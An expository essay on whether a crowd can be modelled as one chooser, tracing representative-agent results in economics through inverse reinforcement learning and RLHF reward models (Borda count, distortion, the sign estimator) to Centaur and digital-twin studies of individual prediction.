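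An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated an economy of varied households and found that a single household could account for the totals only if its utility function was unstable or had the wrong shape. A reward function fitted to a log of many people's behaviour could likewise show odd preferences that none of those people hold.

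### How little carries over to the total

Without conditions like Gorman's, very little about individual behaviour has to carry over to the group. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved this in the 1970s for economies in which people trade goods they already own. A person's excess demand is what she wants to have minus what she has. If all consumers are well-behaved textbook maximisers, their combined excess demand, Z(p), has three properties:

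- It is continuous, so it doesn't jump when prices change slightly.
- Its total value at current prices is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that these three properties are the only ones guaranteed. For any function that has them, some population of textbook consumers has exactly that function as its excess demand, as long as no price is too close to zero. The group can therefore violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, choosing X over Y on one occasion and Y over X on another, even though none of its members ever does.

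Making people more alike doesn't necessarily help. Kirman reports that he and Karl-Josef Koch found the theorem still holds when everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income. Greater differences between people sometimes help, because individual quirks can cancel out. In an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont, preferences are so spread out that total demand is well-behaved even if the only rational thing individuals do is keep to their budgets.

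The theorem shows that consistent people can produce inconsistent totals, though it doesn't mean that real populations usually do. Given Grandmont's example, we also can't conclude from consistent totals that the people behind them are consistent.

### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Even when the totals are consistent, Kirman objects to using the representative's preferences to judge what is good for people, because the representative may prefer one situation to another when every individual prefers the other. Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example of this in 1984.

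A smaller example shows how this can happen. Ana and Ben each buy petrol and other things in three different weeks:

| Week | Price per litre | Income each | Ana buys | Ben buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £20 | 15 litres, £5 of other things | 12 litres, £8 | 27 litres, £13 |
| 2 | £2 | £30 | 14 litres, £2 | 8 litres, £14 | 22 litres, £16 |
| 3 | £3 | £34 | 3 litres, £25 | 6 litres, £16 | 9 litres, £41 |

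Suppose one representative consumer had made the combined purchases. In week 1 this consumer had £40 and could have bought week 2's total for 22 + 16 = £38, so they must prefer week 1's total to week 2's. In week 2 they had £60 and could have bought week 3's total for 18 + 41 = £59, so they must prefer week 2's total to week 3's. They therefore prefer week 1's total to week 3's.

But Ana may rank the weeks 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, while Ben ranks them 2, 3, 1, so both prefer week 3 to week 1. Their purchases are consistent with these rankings because neither ever turned down something affordable that they ranked higher. In week 1, for instance, each had only £20, and Ana's week 3 purchases would have cost £28 and Ben's £22.

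The representative's ranking combines comparisons made by different people. In week 1, Ana could have afforded her week 2 purchases but Ben could not have afforded his, so the preference for week 1 over week 2 comes from her. In week 2, Ben could have afforded his week 3 purchases but Ana could not have afforded hers, so the preference for week 2 over week 3 comes from him. The totals in the last column don't show who could afford what, so an analyst who has only those totals can't tell that the two preferences come from different people.

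The disagreement can be large. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 1997) describes a community with equal incomes in which one price doubles. The total income needed to compensate all the consumers is 56% higher than the total needed to compensate the representative. The paper also shows that gaps this large can't arise if the representative divides spending in the same proportions at every income, or if people's shares of income are fixed and everyone buys more of every good as they get richer.

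Under Gorman's condition, the representative can't rank two options the opposite way from everyone it represents, because its utility is the sum of theirs. The same is true if a planner always distributes income to maximize the planner's own measure of welfare. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) shows that the representative then shares the planner's preferences. But finding a representative who fits the totals doesn't prove that anyone has distributed income this way.

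### When people get in each other's way

So far, each person's options have not depended on what others do, but a driver's travel time can depend on how many others choose the same road. Suppose 100 identical drivers care only about travel time. The river road always takes 40 minutes, and the motorway takes 20 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for each driver on it. The motorway is faster whenever fewer than 100 drivers use it, so drivers switch to it until all 100 are there and the trip takes 40 minutes. If half of them took the river road, the motorway would take 30 minutes and the average would fall to 35, but any driver on the river road could then save time by switching.

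Suppose an analyst treats the crowd as one driver who sends cars each way in the split that maximises the average reward, which is 50 on each road. To explain why all 100 are on the motorway, the analyst has to add a motorway bonus worth at least 20 minutes per trip, even though no driver has such a preference.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, identify this mistake in earlier IRL work on crowds. A mean field game models very many identical agents, each of whom responds to the overall distribution of the others. Earlier researchers had reduced the game to a single Markov decision process whose state is the crowd's distribution and whose reward is the crowd's average reward. Chen and colleagues show that this works only if the agents are fully cooperative, each acting to maximise the average reward. Otherwise the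 inferred reward is biased.

Their alternative is to hold the crowd's behaviour fixed and look for a reward that makes each individual's behaviour a best response to it. In the road example, a driver who sees everyone else on the motorway faces a 40-minute trip either way, so the choice makes sense without any bonus.

One study tested an individual-level method and a crowd-level method on five small simulated games with 100 agents each. In the three non-cooperative games, the individual-level method came close to the behaviour implied by the true reward, while the crowd-level method deviated more. Both methods worked in the two cooperative games, but the individual-level method needed less data because each play of the game supplied 100 individual records and only one record of the crowd.

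Contrary to the paper's claim, a game's only equilibrium isn't always the best outcome for the group. In the road example, the only equilibrium is 5 minutes slower than the best average. The method also assumes that all agents have the same reward function. It can separate what drivers want from the effects of congestion, but it doesn't help when drivers want different things.

### People with similar rewards

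Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study a more favourable case. People's rewards differ, but each person's weights on the features of an option are a shared set plus independent random noise:

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ.

Everyone then acts perfectly on their own weights. The goal is to find a policy that does well by the shared weights, w*.

The researchers show that ordinary IRL methods can do this reasonably well if they match average feature values, as Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method does. With enough demonstrators, the learned policy gets about as much reward as copying a randomly chosen demonstrator. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and there are d features, this reward falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount proportional to dσ. Treating people as one chooser therefore loses less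 reward when they are more alike.

"Enough" can be a lot. To come within ε of the random demonstrator's reward with probability 1 − δ, it is sufficient to have

n ≥ 72 · ln(2/δ) · d / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

demonstrators. With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 0.5 and 95% confidence, that is just over a million people. Fewer may be enough in practice, and large logs do cover that many.

More data can't always close the remaining gap. Suppose the shared weights value speed and scenery equally, and drivers can choose a fast, dull route, a slow, scenic one, or one that is moderately good on both. The third route is best by the shared weights. But drivers who lean towards speed take the fast route, and those who lean towards scenery take the scenic one. With suitable numbers, each route gets exactly a third of the drivers. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a different set of shared weights,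 with a different best route, can produce the same split, so even an unlimited log wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two sets.

One justification for shared weights is an analogy John Rawls drew between morality and grammar. Speakers of a language know the same rules but make mistakes when they talk, and people may likewise share moral rules that they follow imperfectly. The analogy is harder to accept for tastes. A driver who likes scenery more than average isn't making a mistake about how much drivers in general like it. If half of a chatbot's users want short answers and half want long ones, calling the difference noise would treat a real disagreement as error.

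### When one chooser is enough

The conditions depend on what the single chooser is for:

| Purpose | What has to hold | What an analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce majority votes | There are no cycles, for example because everyone has a favourite point on one common scale | Each person's ranking of three or more options |
| Add up people's welfare | People share beliefs about probabilities, rank gambles by expected utility, and have utilities on comparable scales | Beliefs and choices between gambles, but not the scales |
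| Predict total demand exactly | Everyone spends an extra pound in the same way | How each person's spending changes with income |
| Infer rewards from a crowd's overall behaviour | Everyone acts to maximise the average reward | Whether individuals could gain by acting differently, if their rewards are partly known |
| Learn a roughly shared reward | Individual rewards differ from it by small, independent amounts | How far the same people's choices differ consistently from other people's |

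A population that meets none of these conditions can still look like one chooser as long as its members and their circumstances stay the same. The resemblance may end when a change affects some people more than others. Kirman cites a model by Kupiec and Sharpe in which limits on borrowing to buy shares bind only some investors. One representative investor can match the market before the change and another can match it afterwards, but the two have different preferences. A city that fits one reward function to its drivers and then introduces a toll could have the same problem, because the toll matters most to the drivers who can least afford it.

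## What one reward model fitted to many people represents

Chatbot developers usually treat their users as a single chooser. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer pools everyone's choices and fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to them, which gives each answer a single score, r.
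3. The developer trains the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Step 3 can magnify small differences between scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that ideal training multiplies the chatbot's earlier chance of giving each answer by exp(k·r), where r is the answer's score and k is how strongly training favours higher scores, and then rescales the chances to add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by 0.1 and k is 20, the higher-scoring answer ends up with an 88% probability.

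A popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this doesn't avoid the problem of combining different people's preferences, because DPO includes no theory of whose preferences count.

Step 2 works as if one noisy person had made all the choices. If everyone has the same utilities, the scores recover them. If people disagree, the fit still produces a score for each answer, but it is less obvious what the score measures.

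### A majority that barely cares

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example with two types of user. Suppose a chatbot could end its answers with a joke. Compared with no joke, 70% of users value the joke at +1 and 30% value it at −3. Everyone is noisily rational with β = 1, so the first group picks the version with the joke 73.1% of the time and the second group picks it 4.7% of the time. The pooled share is

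0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 ≈ 0.526.

The reward model therefore gives the joke a score of ln(0.526 / 0.474) ≈ +0.10. But the joke's average utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2, so the model gives a positive score to an option that makes users worse off on average.

If the minority hates jokes even more, the average gets much worse and the score hardly moves:

| Minority's utility for the joke | Minority choosing it | Pooled share | Fitted score | Average utility |
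|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% | 59.2% | +0.37 | +0.4 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 52.6% | +0.10 | −0.2 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 51.2% | +0.05 | −2.3 |

Even if the minority never picked the joke, the majority's picks alone would give it 0.7 × 0.731 ≈ 51.2% of all choices. Once the majority who mildly prefer the joke exceed about 68% of users, the model scores the joke higher than the alternative, however much the others hate it.

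Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical case with higher stakes. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which spares most users a small inconvenience but leaves poorer students without information they need to afford college.

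Checking the reward model's predictions wouldn't reveal the problem. In the joke example, the model correctly predicts that 52.6% of new choices will favour the joke.

### Why strong preferences count for so little

One person's choices can lower the pooled share only so far, because nobody can choose an option less than 0% of the time. A user whose score for the joke falls from −3 to −10 goes from rarely picking it to almost never picking it.

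Aouad and colleagues derive a more general version of this for answers with many features. Let θᵢ list person i's weights on the features, and let x list the differences in features between two answers. Person i then picks the first answer with probability pᵢ = σ(x·θᵢ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. The derivation has three steps:

1. Maximum likelihood picks the shared weights θ̂ that make the average of σ(x·θ̂)x over all pairs equal to the average of σ(x·θᵢ)x over all pairs and people. In words, the predicted choices lean towards each feature as much as the recorded ones do.
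2. Suppose the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero. A standard identity, Stein's lemma, then says that the average of σ(x·θ)x equals the covariance matrix of x, times θ, times the average slope of σ at x·θ.
3. The slope of σ is p(1 − p). Cancelling the covariance matrix from both sides leaves

θ̂ ∝ Σ wᵢθᵢ, with wᵢ = the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all pairs.

The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of a person's choice. It is 0.25 for someone who picks each answer half the time and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same one 99% of the time. The fit therefore gives more weight to people whose choices are less consistent.

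Suppose answers vary in detail and friendliness, which are independent and on the same scale. Half of users put a weight of 2 on detail and −1 on friendliness. The other half put 0 on detail and 1 on friendliness. On average, users want detail and are neutral about friendliness. But the first half have stronger preferences, so their w is about 0.14, compared with 0.21 for the second half. The fitted weights for detail and friendliness are therefore in the ratio 1 to 0.23, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the average user likes friendly answers.

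If differences between people are normally distributed, as Aouad and colleagues assume, the people who care most still influence the fit. Their claim that these people have no influence in the limit therefore goes too far. As someone's weights grow, w shrinks at the same rate, so the product wθ levels off instead of vanishing. If one person's weights have a total length of 1 and another's are ten times as large, the second person has about 1.9 times as much influence on the fit as the first, compared with ten times as much in a true average.

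### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues work out how the fitted model ranks any number of answers. They show that it follows the Borda count, the voting rule that fails only Arrow's independence condition. For pairwise choices, an answer's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

BC(a) = average over b of P(a over b).

The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the predicted and recorded wins of each answer must match, so

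BC(a) = average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. They trace the identity to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Suppose people ask a chatbot to review a cover letter, and it can be blunt, balanced or vague. Of its users, 60% rank the reviews blunt, balanced, vague, and 40% rank them balanced, vague, blunt. To keep the numbers simple, assume that everyone always chooses by their ranking and that each pair comes up equally often:

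| Comparison | Recorded share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt over balanced | 60% | 42% |
| Blunt over vague | 60% | 78% |
| Balanced over vague | 100% | 82% |

Blunt wins both of its comparisons, but its average share against the other two is 60%. Balanced averages (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70%, so the reward model ranks it first. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers. Critics of the Borda count complain that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

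The ranking also depends on which other reviews are in the data. Without the vague reviews, blunt reviews would come first with 60% of the choices. Balanced reviews overtake blunt ones once vague reviews make up more than a fifth of the candidates, even though nobody's opinion has changed and nobody ranks vague reviews first. This matters for chatbots because they often write many near-copies of one answer. Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but the developer then has to decide when two answers count as close.

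Users can also gain by lying. If the 60% who like blunt reviews claimed to prefer vague ones to balanced ones, balanced reviews would drop to an average of 40% and blunt reviews would rank first.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. Blunt then counts as winning both its comparisons and ranks first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, a different voting rule that ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Taking the majority vote first can therefore change whose preferences prevail, even though it looks like data cleaning.

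### How the Borda count differs from average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. A user can rank an answer no lower than last, however much it harms them. If people's utilities follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, using percentiles compresses both extremes.

The fitted ranking does match the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each answer, except for some unusual distributions. This condition fails for jokes and Pell Grants, because opinions about including them vary much more than opinions about leaving them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, without such an assumption, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons.

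The same problem can arise when people follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a real data set in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on all the ratings scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness ratings.

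They then fitted a range of possible scores to each answer and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. The best version reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method didn't need to know which instruction each rater had followed. A wide range is a useful warning that something is missing from the data, but it doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or each person wavers.

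### What the scores fit when no scores fit exactly

In the cover letter example, the model predicts that 42% of people will choose blunt over balanced, while the recorded share is 60%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain what such a model converges to. Fitting it is equivalent to minimising

average over pairs of KL(recorded share, predicted share),

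where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two choice probabilities, and pairs that people compare more often count for more. The result is the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the recorded choices, which need not be very close.

More data doesn't remove the remaining error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that a Bradley–Terry model could match and choices that it couldn't. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted shares fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the choices the model could match and from 10.2 to 6.6 for those it couldn't. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so stable scores don't guarantee that the model describes people's choices well.

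They also state that an exact fit is possible if the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently of each other. Developers can check for obvious violations, such as creating each preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

Even an exact fit doesn't show that the scores are average utilities. With only two options, as in the joke example, a Bradley–Terry model can always match the recorded share.

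Real reward models also can't give every answer an independent score. They calculate scores from features, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a model that adds up weighted features can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. This happens because getting that comparison wrong can let the model fit others better. A Borda count that gives each answer an independent score would always rank the second answer higher.

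### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible damage. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that people are noisily rational with the same β. Given unlimited comparisons, a method's distortion is

(best achievable average utility) / (average utility under the method),

taking the population for which this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always does as well as possible. A distortion of 5 means that it can leave people with a fifth of the utility they could have had.

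No method can guarantee a distortion of 1 if each person makes only one comparison. In the joke example, 52.6% of choices favour the joke. The share would be the same if everyone valued the joke at +0.10, but the average utility in the original population is −0.2. With only one choice per person, we can't distinguish the two populations. This is because the logistic function is curved. If the chance of choosing an option rose in a straight line with its utility, we could calculate the average utility from the average chance.

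Gölz and colleagues use a larger example to find how much value this must lose. There are 100 answers, and β is 10. About 4.8% of people value answer A at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value A at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The first group almost always chooses A, and the second chooses it slightly less than half the time. The two groups cancel out, and every comparison between two answers splits 50/50.

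A's average utility is about 0.048 and the others' is about 0.0095, so A is five times as good. But a method that sees only even splits has to guess which answer is A, and it will usually be wrong. As the number of answers grows, the smallest distortion that any method can guarantee approaches

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is about 1.08 when β = 1 and 5.0 when β = 10. More reliable choosers make the problem worse because, when β is high, people choose an option they slightly prefer almost as consistently as one they strongly prefer, so their choices reveal less about how much they care.

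The main methods compare as follows when β is large:

| Method | Distortion when training can change the chatbot freely | Distortion when training must keep it close to its earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about β, at most proportional to β² | can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
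| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, compares answers in pairs instead of scoring each one. It is based on a game in which two chatbots answer the same prompt and a randomly chosen person picks the better answer. The method looks for a chatbot that no rival would beat on average. If Ana, Ben and Chloe's preferences between three routes form a cycle, that chatbot recommends each route a third of the time. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the chatbot always gives that answer, provided that training can change the chatbot freely.

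Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee but doesn't do better in every case. It would always tell the joke, because 52.6% of choices favour doing so. It would always give the blunt review, which 40% of users rank last. We can put the −10 version of the joke example on Gölz and colleagues' scale by giving each person's less preferred option a utility of 0 and setting β to 10. Telling the joke then has an average utility of 0.07, and telling no joke has 0.30. Nash learning therefore leaves people with less than a quarter of the average utility they could have had, which is close to the worst its guarantee allows.

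### How RLHF could do much worse

The exponential result for RLHF depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the chatbot tends to give. Suppose β is again 10 and a chatbot can explain something with a diagram, a summary or a poem. Nearly everyone values the diagram at 1, the summary at 0.1 and the poem at 0. One person in 5,000 values the poem at 1 and the other two at 0.

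On average, the summary is worth about 500 times as much as the poem. But suppose almost every comparison in the data includes a diagram. The poem beats the diagram in about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons, thanks to its few fans, while the summary beats it in about 2.2. The reward model therefore scores the poem above the summary. If the chatbot hardly ever draws diagrams and the penalty stops it from drawing more of them, training pushes it towards poems.

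For this to happen, diagrams have to appear in the comparisons about 22,000 times as often as summaries or poems, which is not typical. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that limits how extreme rewards can be, and they defend RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab is an author of both this paper and the earlier one, which left open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the chatbot's own usual output.

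*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that Nash learning's aim of doing well against the toughest possible rival is pessimistic and may not be right for training a chatbot. Nash learning's guarantee also covers only the population as a whole, so a particular group can do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) tested this by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group. A method that could recommend different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08.

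### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a simpler change to RLHF. Their sign estimator fits scores to agree with as many recorded choices as possible, counting every disagreement equally. The usual method instead fits scores to match the choice probabilities.

Their argument relies on symmetry. Suppose people's deviations from the average utilities are symmetric, so that any pattern of deviations is as common as its exact opposite. The majority then favours the answer with the higher average utility in every pair:

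1. If two answers have the same average utility, the people who lean one way exactly balance those who lean the other way, and choices split 50/50.
2. Increasing the first answer's average utility while keeping the deviations fixed makes everyone more likely to choose it.
3. The first answer therefore gets more than half of the choices if and only if its average utility is higher.

The users who disagree about detail and friendliness meet this condition, because the two halves differ from the average by equal and opposite amounts. With enough varied comparisons, the sign estimator would correctly estimate that the average user is neutral about friendliness. The usual fit gets this wrong even though the users' tastes are symmetric. Many economic models assume that tastes follow a normal distribution, which is also symmetric.

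Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 "digital twins", language-model imitations of real people based on their answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a list of weights to each twin and treated the average of these lists as the truth. They then simulated 200,000 choices and measured the angle between the estimated weights and this average. An angle of 0° is a perfect match, and 90° means the two are unrelated.

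The usual method was off by 63° and the sign estimator by 41°. The usual method's scores ranked 12% of pairs differently from the true average, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. The twins didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the sign estimator can help even when that assumption is false. When the researchers increased the variance of the twins' preferences twelvefold, these shares rose to 18% and 11%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that tracked who made each choice and sorted people into two, three or five groups.

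These results are promising, but an error of 41° is still large, and a language model generated all the preferences. The sign estimator also needs a lot of data, because its guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons. The estimator recovers the order of the average utilities but not the size of the gaps between them.

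The sign estimator doesn't solve the 70/30 example that Aouad and colleagues use to introduce the problem. The joke gets 52.6% of the choices, so the sign estimator also ranks it first, although its average utility is −0.2. Utilities are far from symmetric around that average: 70% of users are 1.2 above it and 30% are 2.8 below. Changing the minority's utility to −10 makes the deviations +3.3 and −7.7, and the estimator still ranks the joke first. No other method could reliably do better with the same data, because the choices could equally have come from people who all like jokes slightly. Asking each person more than once could help, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using how long people take to choose.

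### Whether average utility is the right target

So far we have judged each method by average utility, which requires people's utilities to be comparable. With β set to 1 for everyone, a user with a utility of −10 may find jokes unbearable, or may mildly dislike them and never misclick. If the second explanation is right, the reward model's low weight for such users looks much more sensible.

Even if we can compare utilities between people, we might care how evenly people benefit. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who dislikes inequality would choose the first. One rule that favours the first answer is to multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. With one person from each half, this gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the first answer and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second.

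Giving extreme preferences less weight also isn't always bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues think average utility would serve the low-income students better, but they warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Under average utility, a small group that passionately wanted a chatbot to insult its opponents could outweigh a large majority that mildly preferred politeness.

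*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* leaves open whether developers should aim for average utility, a separate utility for each group or person, or a compromise that works well across people. A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't settle this question, although it can be mistaken for a measure of what "people" prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that pooling comparisons doesn't recover a neutral "human preference". The scores depend on which pairs the developer collected, how people chose and which loss function the developer used.

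The average also need not describe any individual user. In the joke example it is −0.2, but every user is at +1 or −3. *PEBS* (2026) makes a similar point about raters who use a 0–100 scale differently. A reward model fitted to their pooled scores describes an average rater who matches none of them.

If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, it maximises average utility by leaving out the joke, which gives everyone 0. If it could tell the two groups apart, it could tell the joke to the 70% who like it and leave it out for the rest. The average would then be +0.7, and nobody would get the version they like less.

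## How well models of the crowd predict the individual

Whether a chatbot can find out which of its users like jokes depends on how well a model trained on many people's choices predicts what one person will do. Google's route rewards differed by region, but each region had one set of rewards for all its drivers, so the regional differences don't show how well such a model predicts individuals.

Researchers have tested individual predictions more directly with language models, training some on records of psychology experiments and building digital twins that imitate particular people.

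### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a language model trained on 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They rewrote each person's session as plain text, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the choices.

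The researchers first tested Centaur on new people. They trained it on 90% of the participants in each experiment and used it to predict the choices of the other 10%. For each prediction, they gave Centaur a record of everything the person had done so far in that session. They scored it by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Centaur scored 0.44, which is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of e^−0.44 ≈ 64%. The equivalent figures were 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment.

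The model also did well when the experiments changed. Its training data included a game about spaceships, and it predicted choices better than Llama and a specialised model when the spaceships were replaced with magic carpets. It also predicted better than both in a gambling game with three options instead of two. It did better than Llama on logic problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

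The comparison with specialised models may slightly overstate Centaur's advantage. For each specialised model, Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants and applied it to each new person, while Centaur could adjust to a person's earlier choices. A specialised model fitted to each person separately might have done better.

### A spread of strategies

If Centaur only described an average person, its simulated players would all behave in much the same way. Binz and colleagues tested this by having it play whole games, feeding its own choices back to it.

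In the spaceship game, each ship usually flies to one planet but occasionally goes to the other. Suppose a ship goes to its less common planet and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats rewarded choices will pick the same ship again, while one who thinks about where the ships go will pick the other ship, because it usually flies to the planet with the treasure. Some people play the first way, some the second, and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated players showed the same spread.

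This is good evidence that Centaur captures more than an average, but a model can reproduce the right mix of behaviour without correctly predicting which person will do what. If 70% of a chatbot's users like jokes and it tells them to a random 70%, it matches the overall proportion but gives 42% of users the style they like less. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data neglect individual differences, and they hope to add information such as age and personality.

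### Does predicting behaviour explain it?

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur is on the way to "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". They point out that serious theories of memory rule out some patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time. Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the real one if it were in the data, so we can't infer from its success which mental process produced people's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann identified the closely related problem that many different combinations of planner and reward produce the same behaviour.

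In *TAMING THE CENTAUR(S) WITH LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the structure of the spaceship game without training them on it. Some of these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did.

Generating behaviour is also harder than predicting the next choice. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that the behaviour Centaur generates differs systematically from people's. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories developed from Centaur's simulated choices can still hold for real people, at least in a task that resembles Centaur's training data and in which each choice is independent of the last.

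Centaur might also be ignoring the task and simply extrapolating from a person's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), using smaller models trained on the same data. When they hid the details of what people had seen and how their choices had turned out, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so the models must have been using those details.

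Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new people in familiar experiments. Each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before. Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable. That seems reasonable, but the limit on prediction may partly reflect how little one session reveals about a person.

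In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) recommend checking a model's fit across individuals and conditions as well as overall. Centaur's training data make this difficult because they don't link a person's choices across experiments. Centaur therefore couldn't learn from them whether, for example, people who explore more in one game also take more risks in another.

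Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected linked data from 591 people, assigning each six of twelve tasks. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. When it predicted decisions about risk and delay from a different kind of task, it scored 0.720, compared with 0.802 for Centaur (lower is better). The improvement depended on seeing the right person's earlier choices, so the model had learned something about individuals. But an ordinary language model with the same information and no special training scored 0.735, and Cross-Centaur's predictions still varied less than people did.

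### The Columbia digital-twin study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test of digital twins. The researchers started with a panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. For each person, they gave GPT-4.1 all the answers and told it to respond as that person would.

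They then invited the real people back for 19 new studies and put the same questions to the twins. The studies covered topics such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and misinformation. In total, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance.

They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

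| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given the 500 answers were no more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, since the difference of 0.002 was well within chance. Accuracy fell by only 0.014 when the twins had no information about the person. Random answers score as high as 0.629 because the response scale limits how far off a guess can be. If someone answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, a random answer is off by 1.7 points on average and still scores 0.71.

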